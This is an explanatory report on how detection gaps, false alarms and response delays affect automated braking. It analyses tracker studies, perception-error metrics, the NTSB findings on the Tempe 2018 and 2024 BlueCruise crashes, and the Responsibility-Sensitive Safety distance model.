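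Per-frame recall can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models* (Jagnandan, Haile and colleagues, 2026) tests a camera system on recordings from a four-legged robot walking through forests and city streets. The system recognised only 38 percent of the frames in which a collision was less than a second away, but it flagged at least one such frame for 20 of the 22 obstacles.

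For a vehicle at 120 km/h, a single alarm in the last second before impact comes far too late to stop. About half of the system's alarms were false, so a vehicle could not safely brake hard for each one. If it waited for three consecutive detections from a detector that detects the obstacle in 38 percent of frames, it would wait 28 frames on average.

### What a gap does to braking

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) uses a simulator to measure how gaps in detection affect braking. The simulated vehicle had a lidar detector, a simple tracker and two common driver-assistance functions. Adaptive cruise control kept the vehicle at least 1.8 s behind the one ahead. Automatic emergency braking activated when the time to collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed, fell below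 1.2 s.

With normal detection, an automated vehicle following another vehicle on a highway had no collisions in 120 runs. When researchers repeated the scenario with the lead vehicle missing from the detections for more than 0.4 s, the automated vehicle collided in 27.3 percent of runs. On average, it began to brake 0.6 s after braking became necessary at the true distance, and the shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 s.

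Braking was late because, when the lead vehicle reappeared, the braking function treated it as a new object and started assessing the danger again. At full speed, the example car travels 20 m during a 0.6 s delay, slightly more than the 18.9 m it has to spare.

In stop-and-go traffic, gaps in detection caused fewer collisions, but the vehicle came within 1 m of the one ahead in 34.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.3 percent normally. When detections flickered rapidly from frame to frame, the vehicle repeatedly braked and released the brakes in 52.4 percent of runs.

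The researchers scripted the gaps in detection, so the 27.3 percent applies only once a gap has occurred and does not estimate how often such crashes happen on real roads. They do not state the speeds. Their braking rules were deliberately simple, and a vehicle with a better tracker might have kept tracking the lead vehicle through a gap.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent, which makes the exact percentages less convincing than the mechanism. Neither 27.3 nor 2.3 percent of 120 runs is a whole number, so the sample behind them is unclear. Emergency braking was set to start at a time to collision of 1.2 s, yet it occurred in 6.1 percent of the normal runs, where the shortest time to collision was 1.6 s.

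Piazzoni and colleagues found a compatible result using Apollo, a complete driving program. Apollo approached a vehicle travelling at 7, 10 or 15 m/s (25 to 54 km/h) and followed it to a red light, while a two-state Markov chain like the one above determined when the vehicle disappeared from Apollo's input. They ran each setting at least 30 times. The share of runs without a collision increased as the share of frames in which Apollo received the vehicle rose to about 75 percent, but further increases made no difference. The longest gap mattered much more, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

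Frequent short interruptions in detection were therefore easy to handle behind a vehicle in the same lane, but dangerous with the pedestrian who crossed the road. The software has reason to brake for a vehicle already in the lane across a range of estimated speeds, but it has reason to brake for a pedestrian at the roadside only when it can predict the pedestrian's path, which requires an unbroken track.

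### Carrying tracks through gaps

The obvious remedy is to keep tracking a missed object along its predicted path. Taherin and colleagues do this for at most two consecutive frames (0.4 s), and only for objects whose last detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. This raised their detection score from 0.577 to 0.617 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest gain from any part of their system. Windows of five frames (1 s) or eight frames made the results worse, because boxes stayed in place after the objects had moved or gone.

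Many trackers give up sooner than that. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, gave seven trackers the same lidar detections of pedestrians, recorded by a mobile robot on a university campus. They selected gaps that followed at least 0.5 s of continuous detection. For each gap they asked whether the tracker kept reporting the right person in roughly the right place, and whether it recognised the person afterwards:

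| Tracker | Still correct after a 1.0 s gap | Recognised the person after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleTrack | 45.4% | 50.0% |
| PedRefTrack (their own) | 37.0% | 69.8% |
| Fast-Poly | under 1% | 55.8% |
| CBMOT | under 1% | 41.9% |
| AB3DMOT, GNN-PMB, ELPTNet | under 1% | under 5% |

A version of PedRefTrack that received each person's true identity and movement was still correct after 1.0 s in 86.8 percent of gaps, so better prediction could close much of the difference. The trackers near the bottom mostly stop reporting an object soon after they lose it, though some keep it in memory. An unreported object in memory does not help braking during the gap, but its history is still available when detection resumes.

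PedRefTrack sets separate times for reporting a person it no longer detects and for keeping them in memory. It continues to report the person for between 0.5 and 2 s, and for longer if it has recently predicted their movements accurately. It stops sooner if the person is about to come within 0.5 m of someone else, because it is then likely to mix them up. After it stops reporting, it keeps a moving person in memory for 2.5 s and a stationary one for 5 s. These times suit a robot among pedestrians, and a motorway vehicle would need different ones.

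How quickly a prediction becomes inaccurate depends on what the object does while it is undetected. A stationary car is the easiest case, where a 1 m/s error in the tracker's speed estimate puts the predicted position off by 1 m after one second. If a vehicle ahead starts braking at 7 m/s² just as the detector loses it, the prediction after one second puts that vehicle 3.5 m too far ahead and 7 m/s too fast, and both errors make the situation look safer than it is. In the opposite error, the automated vehicle keeps braking for an object that has left the lane.

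Motro and Ghosh's tracker estimates whether the detector can currently see each object. This raised a standard tracking score slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 out of 100 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Tracking persistent false alarms in the same way helped much more, raising the score by 5.2 and 14.1 points. The score weights all frames equally, including those in the few long detection gaps that could cause a crash.

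Carrying a track forward helps only with objects that the tracker has already confirmed, so it cannot help when the stationary car first comes into range. The software that plans the braking also has no indication that the detector has missed an object. *TRIM* (2026) addresses this problem with a monitor for lidar detectors, which checks activity inside the detector's neural network over several frames for signs that the detector is missing an object or soon will. The monitor can raise false alarms, and it raises more of them when it is set to catch more misses.

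Another response is to slow down whenever detections become unstable. In Ganiuly and colleagues' simulation, this cut highway collisions from 27.3 to 9.4 percent of runs and made journeys 6.8 percent longer. A separate rule that required three consecutive detections before emergency braking cut false emergency stops by 63.7 percent but added the confirmation delay calculated above.

### Braking lightly while waiting

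A vehicle can brake gently when it first detects an obstacle, then brake hard or release the brakes once it has more sensor data.

At p = 0.5, the wait for three detections in a row is 1.4 s, ignoring all other delays. If the example car keeps its speed during the wait, it travels 46.7 m and then needs 111.1 m to stop at 5 m/s², for a total of 157.8 m. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during the wait, it travels 44.7 m and slows to 30.5 m/s (110 km/h). It then needs 93.2 m to stop at 5 m/s², for a total of 137.9 m, about 20 m less than without the early braking.

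Light braking saves distance mainly because hard braking then begins at a lower speed. As a rule of thumb, the fraction of the waiting distance saved equals the light deceleration divided by the hard one, here 2/5 or 40 percent. The example car still hits the stationary car, but at 32 km/h instead of 60.

With the shorter wait of 0.8 s and a detector that improves as the car approaches, light braking can prevent the crash. The car stops after 126.5 m, compared with 137.4 m without light braking. That leaves 3.5 m to spare, which only 0.1 s of additional delay would use up, so the computing and brake build-up would still have to take less time or the braking would have to be harder.

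If the detection turns out to be false, the car will have slowed by 10 km/h after braking at 2 m/s² for 1.4 s. A driver behind who did not react would be 2 m closer by then. Drivers often brake harder than this in ordinary traffic.

The risk to the vehicle behind seems small even when a false alarm causes much harder braking. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) considered two vehicles travelling at 130 km/h, with the one in front braking at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm. They calculated that a one-second alarm could cause a rear-end crash with serious injuries only if the vehicle behind was less than 20 m away, a gap of about half a second. In the recorded German motorway traffic they used, a false alarm had to last longer than one second to have noticeable consequences.

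The calculation counts only serious injuries, so it leaves out minor collisions and the discomfort of a car that keeps slowing for no visible reason. A vehicle that brakes at the first detection, without waiting for confirmation, would often slow this way because it would also brake for isolated false detections.

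## False alarms, and crashes in which the system did not brake in time

Software that braked at the first sign of an obstacle would seldom brake late, but it would often brake unnecessarily. Engineers therefore make it wait for better evidence. This wait is part of the total delay budget, along with the delays from the sensors, the computer and the brakes. For the example car, that budget is 0.57 s. In fatal crashes in Tempe in 2018 and in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024, vehicles that could brake by themselves did not brake for the obstacle. In each crash, the person responsible for watching the road also failed to act in time.

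### Why the software waits

A detector that is almost always right can still make a car brake for nothing more often than for real obstacles, because harmless objects that resemble obstacles are much more common. As an invented example, suppose a motorway car passes five objects per kilometre that could be confused with a stopped car in its lane, such as signs, bridge piers or vans parked on the shoulder. Suppose it meets a real stopped car in its lane once in 100,000 km. If the software misclassifies one harmless object in 10,000, it is right about 99.99 percent of them, but the car still brakes for nothing 50 times for every real obstacle. For false alarms to be no more common than real ones, the software could misclassify only one harmless object in 500,000.

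For the vehicle behind, how long the car brakes in a false alarm matters as much as how hard it brakes. The driver in the earlier example, who follows at 120 km/h and reacts after 1.5 s, needs a gap of about 68 m if the example car brakes to a standstill at 9 m/s². If the car brakes that hard for only one second and then continues at its reduced speed, the driver needs about 15 m, and if it brakes for two seconds, about 32 m. More false alarms are therefore acceptable if the software keeps checking the obstacle while braking, and releases the brakes when the obstacle proves false, than if it always brakes to a stop.

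The right threshold also depends on how harmful each error is. If a collision is M times as harmful as a needless emergency stop, braking does less expected harm than not braking once the probability that the obstacle is real exceeds 1/(1 + M). For M = 100, that is about 1 percent. In the invented example, one alarm in 51 is real, or 2 percent, so by this rule the car should brake at every alarm. Its owner would then experience 50 needless emergency stops for each collision prevented, and would probably switch the system off.

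The software does not have to decide at once, though. The example car travels 3.3 m while it waits for one more lidar frame, and that frame may give it enough information to decide. The car can wait and still stop in time as long as some of the delay budget remains. After that, every further tenth of a second raises the impact speed. A sensible rule therefore allows more time for a distant obstacle than for a close one, unlike a rule that always requires the same number of consecutive detections.

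In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, after receiving 354 complaints from drivers in nine months. The complaints concerned braking while driver assistance was in use, mostly at motorway speeds.

### Expressing both errors as braking

Ordinary detection scores count errors without regard to their consequences, so a missed car parked in the next street can weigh as much as a missed car 10 m ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert each error into the braking it would require. They propose one measure for each kind of error:

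- False Speed Reduction (FSR) applies to objects that aren't there. For each frame in which the false object appears, they calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid it. They then multiply the average by the time the object persists, which gives a speed in m/s.
- Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) applies to real objects that the detector missed. It is the hardest braking, in m/s², that avoiding the object would have required at any moment while it remained undetected.

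For an obstacle moving at constant speed, the required deceleration in both cases is:

a = u² / (2(R − ut))

Here u is the speed at which the vehicle approaches the object, R is the distance to it and t is the delay before braking. If the object is stationary, this is the stopping-distance formula solved for the deceleration. For missed objects, the calculation also includes the object's acceleration.

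Kaul and colleagues assume a delay of 0.3 s. The table applies their calculation to the stationary car in the running example, and repeats it with a delay of 1 s, which is closer to the timings measured on a full-size vehicle:

| Distance to the undetected car | Time to collision | Braking needed, 0.3 s delay | Braking needed, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 4.5 s | 4.0 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 130 m | 3.9 s | 4.6 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
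| 100 m | 3.0 s | 6.2 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² |
| 80 m | 2.4 s | 7.9 m/s² | 11.9 m/s² |
| 66 m | 2.0 s | 9.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |

Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical if avoiding a collision would take braking of 4 m/s² or more, and they cap the measure at 10 m/s², about the most a car can achieve. On the scale they use for time to collision, anything above 3 s is safe. The stationary car at 130 m is safe by time to collision but critical by required braking. Required braking is more useful here because time to collision doesn't account for how much longer a fast car takes to stop.

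FSR can reveal a false alarm that seems minor in every individual frame. In one recording, for 19 s, a false object stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at about 8 m/s (29 km/h). Avoiding it never required braking at more than 1.6 m/s², but the FSR was 7.2 m/s. In another recording, a detector missed a real vehicle in the lane ahead for 16 s, and the MDR peaked at only 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing down.

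They tested three combinations of detector and tracker on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint used lidar alone, and BEVFusion used lidar and cameras. These are the results for cars:

| Dataset | System | Critical misses (MDR of 4 m/s² or more) | Critical false cars (FSR of 2.5 m/s or more) | Sum of all FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 696 | 4,816 | 60,242 m/s |
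| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 764 | 3,468 | 39,955 m/s |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 919 | 454 | 4,723 m/s |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 2,024 | 312 | 5,315 m/s |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 1,560 | 372 | 12,025 m/s |
| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 1,827 | 100 | 1,780 m/s |

On nuScenes, BEVFusion produced about a tenth as many critical false cars as AB3DMOT, but 32 percent more critical misses. On Argoverse 2 it did better than AB3DMOT on both, so a better detector can reduce both errors at once. A simple count of false cars can be misleading. CenterPoint reported more of them than AB3DMOT on nuScenes, 40,172 against 36,239, but they caused a third less braking in total.

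Some of these differences may come from the confidence threshold. Kaul and colleagues used 0.1 for every system, but a score of 0.1 does not mean the same thing across detectors. A fair comparison would require running each system at many thresholds.

The counts of critical misses also greatly overstate the danger. The researchers counted an error as critical if the two vehicles could physically reach the same place within five seconds, without considering lanes. About 90 percent of the critical misses among nuScenes cars were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. When the researchers applied a stricter test to all the nuScenes results, critical misses fell from 2,946 to 47 and critical false objects from 12,562 to 99, which leaves few cases for comparing detectors.

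FSR can exceed the speed a vehicle would lose, because the calculation uses the recorded speed in every frame, as if the vehicle had not already slowed down for the false object. The largest value in the study is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. Kaul and colleagues recommend both measures for finding errors worth examining but warn against using them to certify a vehicle as safe. A vehicle cannot use either measure while driving, because both require knowing which detections are wrong.

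### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system under test struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

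The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before the impact, when the vehicle was 350 ft (107 m) away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). It kept detecting her until the crash, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian and kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | unknown object | stationary |
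| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | unknown object | stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the Volvo's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate a speed and usually assumed that the object was stationary. Once it had recorded a few positions under the same classification, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It had no such assumption for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 s before impact, but 0.3 s later that was no longer possible.

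The pedestrian walked roughly 30 ft (9 m) from where the system first detected her to the Volvo's lane in 5.6 s, a brisk pace of about 1.6 m/s. A tracker that kept her past positions regardless of how the system classified her could have estimated that speed within a second or so and predicted that she would enter the Volvo's lane.

Uber's software also delayed braking by design. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If it could still avoid the collision afterwards, it would brake within the two limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gently, without braking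 hard to reduce the impact.

Uber told the NTSB that the purpose was to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The concern had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle, but it is unclear how many of those followed unnecessary braking.

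In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 s before impact, so the one-second suppression ended with 0.2 s left, when the system sounded the alert. The operator began to steer 0.02 s before the impact, which occurred at 39 mph (63 km/h). The Volvo had slowed a little by then, but only because it was going to turn right at the next junction.

At 44 mph, braking at 7 m/s² takes 28 m. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase meant that reaching that deceleration took 1.4 s, which adds about 13 m. The Volvo therefore needed 41 m to stop, and it first detected the pedestrian at 107 m. That left 3.3 s to recognize the hazard, or 2.3 s if the software also used its one-second suppression period. The vehicle could have stopped within Uber's own limits if it had started braking about 2.1 s before impact. At that moment, the software classified her as a bicycle traveling in the next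 lane.

The NTSB made a similar estimate for an attentive driver braking at 0.92 g (9 m/s²), the limit that police tests found for the vehicle on that road. It concluded that the driver could have stopped by braking within 3.5 s of the first detection. It appears to have subtracted the vehicle's 2.1 s stopping time from the 5.6 s available. But a vehicle braking to a stop travels half as far as one that keeps its speed for the same time, so the distance formula gives 4.3 s.

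When the software recognised the emergency, the Volvo was about 22 m from the pedestrian. It needed 27 m to stop at 7 m/s², so it was too late to stop within that limit. Braking at 7 m/s² immediately would have cut the impact speed from 63 to just under 30 km/h. But if the braking had built up only as fast as Uber allowed, the impact speed would have been about 56 km/h. Removing only the one-second suppression would therefore have made little difference to the impact.

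A crossing pedestrian keeps moving, so the vehicle doesn't always need to stop. Volvo simulated how its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, would have responded. It would have begun braking 1.4 s before impact, only slightly earlier than when Uber's software recognised the emergency. Even so, the simulated vehicle avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

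Uber had switched off Volvo's system because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, it solved both problems and kept Volvo's system on. It also changed its own software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake even when a collision is unavoidable. It removed the suppression and raised the limit on how fast deceleration can change to 20 m/s³, which cuts the time needed to reach 7 m/s² from 1.4 s to 0.35 s.

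In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 m and started braking more than 4 s before the original moment of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 9 m, so the software can ignore most distant objects. The result is therefore little evidence about false alarms at 45 mph, the speed of Uber's earlier tests.

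### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

In the two 2024 crashes, described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at night while BlueCruise, a level 2 driver-assistance system, was steering and controlling their speed. On 24 February 2024, one hit a Honda in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing its driver. On 3 March, the other hit a Hyundai Elantra in the left lane of a motorway in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph (117 km/h). The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota, and both of them died. Neither Ford recorded any braking or evasive steering, by the car or its driver.

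Two separate functions could have slowed the cars: adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking.

Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. It can still follow a car that slows to a stop in front of it. Ford told the NTSB that it did this to avoid false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge supports, since sudden braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. It also said that the system is more likely to make errors in picking out the right object at the longer distances that higher speeds require. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

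The arithmetic supports Ford's point about distance. From 65 mph, a car braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs 141 m to stop, not counting any delay before it starts braking. At that distance, radar has difficulty telling a stopped car from the bridge above it. But BlueCruise's hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), so between 65 and 80 mph a driver could take both hands off the wheel even though the cruise control would not slow down for a stationary vehicle.

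Emergency braking had no such speed limit for vehicles ahead, but it required maximum confidence in the detection, which Ford's software rates from 0 to 5 using combined camera and radar data. The collision warning, which does less harm when it is wrong, has no minimum confidence. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of such systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed.

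The San Antonio road gave a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 ft (396 m), or about 12 s. At the Ford's speed, braking at 5 m/s² takes 112 m, so the delay budget from that point would have been about 8.5 s. The driver of the car ahead had changed lanes at least 5 s earlier, so that car did not suddenly reveal the Honda. What the Ford's sensors detected is unknown, because the module that should have stored this recorded nothing. Another module recorded that the Ford never requested emergency braking.

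In Philadelphia, the road curved over a slight crest, and the NTSB calculated that the Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 ft (160 m), or about 5 s away at the Ford's speed. If nothing blocked the view, the delay budget was 1.9 s with braking at 5 m/s². But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles, and the investigators could not establish when. The Ford may therefore have had a clear view for much less than 5 s.

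Here the Ford did record its last two seconds. The table compares the vehicle that its software identified ahead with the actual distance to the Elantra, calculated from the Ford's speed:

| Time before impact | Vehicle identified ahead | Actual distance to the Elantra |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | moving, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right | 64 and 57 m |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | none | 51 to 19 m |
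| 0.4 s | stationary, 15 m ahead, confidence 0 | 13 m |
| 0.2 s | stationary, 8 m ahead, confidence 0 | 6 m |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. The system first recorded the Elantra 0.4 s before the impact, most likely from the radar alone, since the camera never detected a threat. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 s, but it is unknown whether the driver received it.

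Judging by the recorded data, a lower confidence threshold would hardly have helped. If the Ford had braked at 9 m/s² the instant it recorded the Elantra at 15 m, it would still have hit it at 99 km/h. However, the module stores data only on the vehicle that the software considers to be ahead in the lane, so the sensors may have detected the Elantra earlier and the software may have dismissed it. A camera image from one second before the impact shows the Elantra about 30 m away, with a person standing beside it.

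The Ford's speed removed most of its margin. At the 45 mph (72 km/h) limit that applied in the roadworks, braking at 5 m/s² takes 40 m, so the Ford would have had a delay budget of 1.2 s even if the Elantra had come into view only at 64 m. At its actual speed, even with no delay, it would have needed to brake at 7.9 m/s² from 64 m. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the Ford's warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the impact. It judged both crashes to be outside the system's capabilities at the time, although a US rule due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 covers such conditions.

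BlueCruise let the driver exceed the speed limit, and Ford's map still showed the normal 55 mph limit for that stretch. The NTSB recommended that Ford restrict speeding while BlueCruise is on and prevent drivers from using it with emergency braking switched off. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that tie the maximum speed of such systems to their capabilities. By the stopping-distance formula, a car that drives hands-free at 80 mph, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 5 m/s², must reliably detect a stationary vehicle from 146 m away to stop in time.

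In October 2024, NHTSA opened another investigation after four crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, which shorten the detection distance. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could recognise poor visibility and respond appropriately.

### The drivers

All three vehicles relied on a person to notice what the software missed. The NTSB named that person's failure as the probable cause in each case and concluded that an attentive driver would have had the chance to act. These findings concern supervision and do not mean that the vehicles detected the obstacles well enough. Without a supervising driver, detection and braking would have been the only protection.

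In Tempe, the operator was streaming a television show on a phone she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards that area for 34 percent of the time the Volvo was moving. She looked down again about 6 s before the impact and looked up about 1 s before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to respond.

Uber's design nevertheless made the operator's task difficult. Its software suppressed braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over, but did not signal when that second began. Many surprised drivers take 1.5 s or longer to brake, so the operator would have had to spot the danger before the software did to make use of that second. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one a few months earlier.

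The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last 5 s he looked at the road for at most 0.4 s in total, according to one passage of the investigation, or for about 1 s, according to another. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

Ford's camera-based monitoring system warned the driver 29 s and 8 s before the impact but classified him as attentive during the last 5 s. It issued a warning only after he had looked away for 5 s without a break, and a 0.2 s glance at the road reset the timer. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 m in 5 s, more than the example car's entire stopping distance.

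In Philadelphia, the monitoring system classified the driver as attentive with high confidence because her face and eyes pointed forward. The system's image shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal standard of 0.08, and found that alcohol, distraction and speed all contributed to the crash.

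Other drivers at both crash sites did react. In San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes more quickly than usual and avoided the Honda. In Philadelphia, the Genesis driver swerved and avoided the stopped cars, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

Rare events are a problem for supervising drivers as well as for the software. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people briefly saw road scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard, and missed 57 percent of the sudden, obvious hazards. It also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers looked at something inside the car before a hazard appeared. They responded in 1.5 s on average and had no collisions after glances shorter than 1.1 s, but took 2 s and collided more often after glances longer than 1.6 s. At 120 km/h, a car travels 17 m in that extra half second,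 which is almost all of the example car's 18.9 m allowance for delay.

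## Formal models of a safe distance, and what they take for granted about perception

A formal safety model is a set of mathematical rules that software can check while the vehicle is driving, with a proof that a vehicle obeying them will not cause certain kinds of crash. Several of these models build on the stopping-distance calculation and differ most in how they treat an obstacle that the sensors detect late or miss.

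### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Much of the later work starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driving cameras and software. They point out that no vehicle can rule out every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the automated vehicle never causes a crash. Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, which leads to a minimum following distance:

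d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, here the automated vehicle, and v_f is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time, which corresponds to the total delay.
- a_acc is the hardest acceleration the rear car might apply during the response time.
- b_min is the least deceleration that the rear car guarantees once it brakes.
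- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the car in front.

The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop if it is speeding up when the car in front brakes. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while braking. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 120 km/h. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it accelerates at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 16.9 m during the response time and another 117.9 m while braking, and the front car stops in 69.4 m. The minimum distance is 65.4 m, slightly less than a two-second gap. With a response time of 1 s, it would be 89.7 m.

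For a stationary car, v_f is zero and the last term disappears, so the minimum distance is 134.8 m. The car in the running example detects the stationary car at 130 m, which is too late by this rule, although the simpler formula leaves 2.2 m to spare. The difference comes from the acceleration that RSS assumes during the response time. If the car can guarantee that it won't speed up during that time, a_acc is zero and RSS gives the ordinary stopping distance of 127.8 m.

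Under RSS, a situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below the minimum, which must happen before any rear-end collision. At that moment the rear car still has just enough room to avoid one. If it accelerates no harder than a_acc for the response time and then brakes at b_min or harder, it either stops or restores a safe gap before reaching the car in front. If the gap later becomes unsafe again, the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a check of the car-following rule with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems. This check leaves little doubt about the mathematics, but the proof applies to a real car only if the car satisfies the assumptions.

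Mobileye has also adapted RSS to driver assistance. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes a variant with a different braking profile for preventive braking, and its guarantee holds only if all road users comply with RSS.

### When the response time starts

In the proof, the response time starts when the gap becomes dangerous, whether or not the vehicle has detected the other car. This makes little difference in ordinary following, because the vehicle is already tracking the car in front and only has to notice the braking. It matters more with a stationary car, which the vehicle may not have detected yet. Under the RSS rule, the example car's gap becomes dangerous at 134.8 m, so at 130 m it has already used 0.14 s of its 0.5 s response time. If it first detects an unlit car at 60 m, the gap became dangerous 2.2 s earlier, and the guarantee no longer holds.

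RSS has a rule for road users that the vehicle can't see. The exposure time is the first moment when nothing blocks the straight line between the vehicle and the object. From then on, the vehicle must respond to the object. Before then, it must allow for hidden road users, except in situations that could arise only through unreasonable behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention sensor range as one reason why a vehicle may fail to see something, but their definition depends only on the line of sight. An unlit car 130 m ahead on a straight road therefore counts as exposed even if no sensor has detected it, and RSS applies its rules for visible objects, which presuppose that the vehicle knows about the car.

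RSS also deliberately accepts one kind of late detection, which occurs when a car follows another that swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment. The follower may have assumed that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that traffic could not flow normally without this assumption. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a follower allowing for a hidden stationary car would need a gap of 45 m even with instant braking at 10 m/s², and drivers often keep much less.

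The example car needs 127.8 m to stop, about twice the RSS gap of 65 m, so it would hit the stationary car unless it could steer around it. RSS still requires the example car to brake, and to steer away if it can do so safely, but under RSS it would not be responsible for the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that perhaps nobody would be responsible, since the driver who swerved was not in the collision.

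### Redundant sensors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception errors separately from driving decisions, and aim for no more than one crash caused by a perception error per billion hours of driving. Testing for this directly would take more than a billion hours, so they propose three sensing systems that use different technologies. Each system classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the vehicle uses the majority result.

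If each system makes a dangerous miss with a probability of at most p per hour, and a dangerous false alarm with the same probability, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most:

P = 6cp²

Here c measures how much more often two systems fail together than they would by coincidence. If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1, the result is 0.6 errors per billion hours. Engineers could then test each system separately over roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

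The result depends on c. If c is 100, meaning two systems fail together 100 times as often as they would by chance, the bound rises to 60 errors in a billion hours. Measuring c directly would require observing joint failures, which are about as rare as the events the method is meant to save engineers from testing for.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c is small because the sensors rely on different physics. Radar works in bad weather but reacts to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras are affected by bad weather but not by metal. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report false ones. But fog also shortens lidar's range, so both can miss the same car. Two sensors can also fail together for unrelated reasons. At night, the camera may not see an unlit stationary car while the radar software discards its echo as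 roadside clutter. Two of the three systems would then report a clear lane, which is enough to decide a majority vote.

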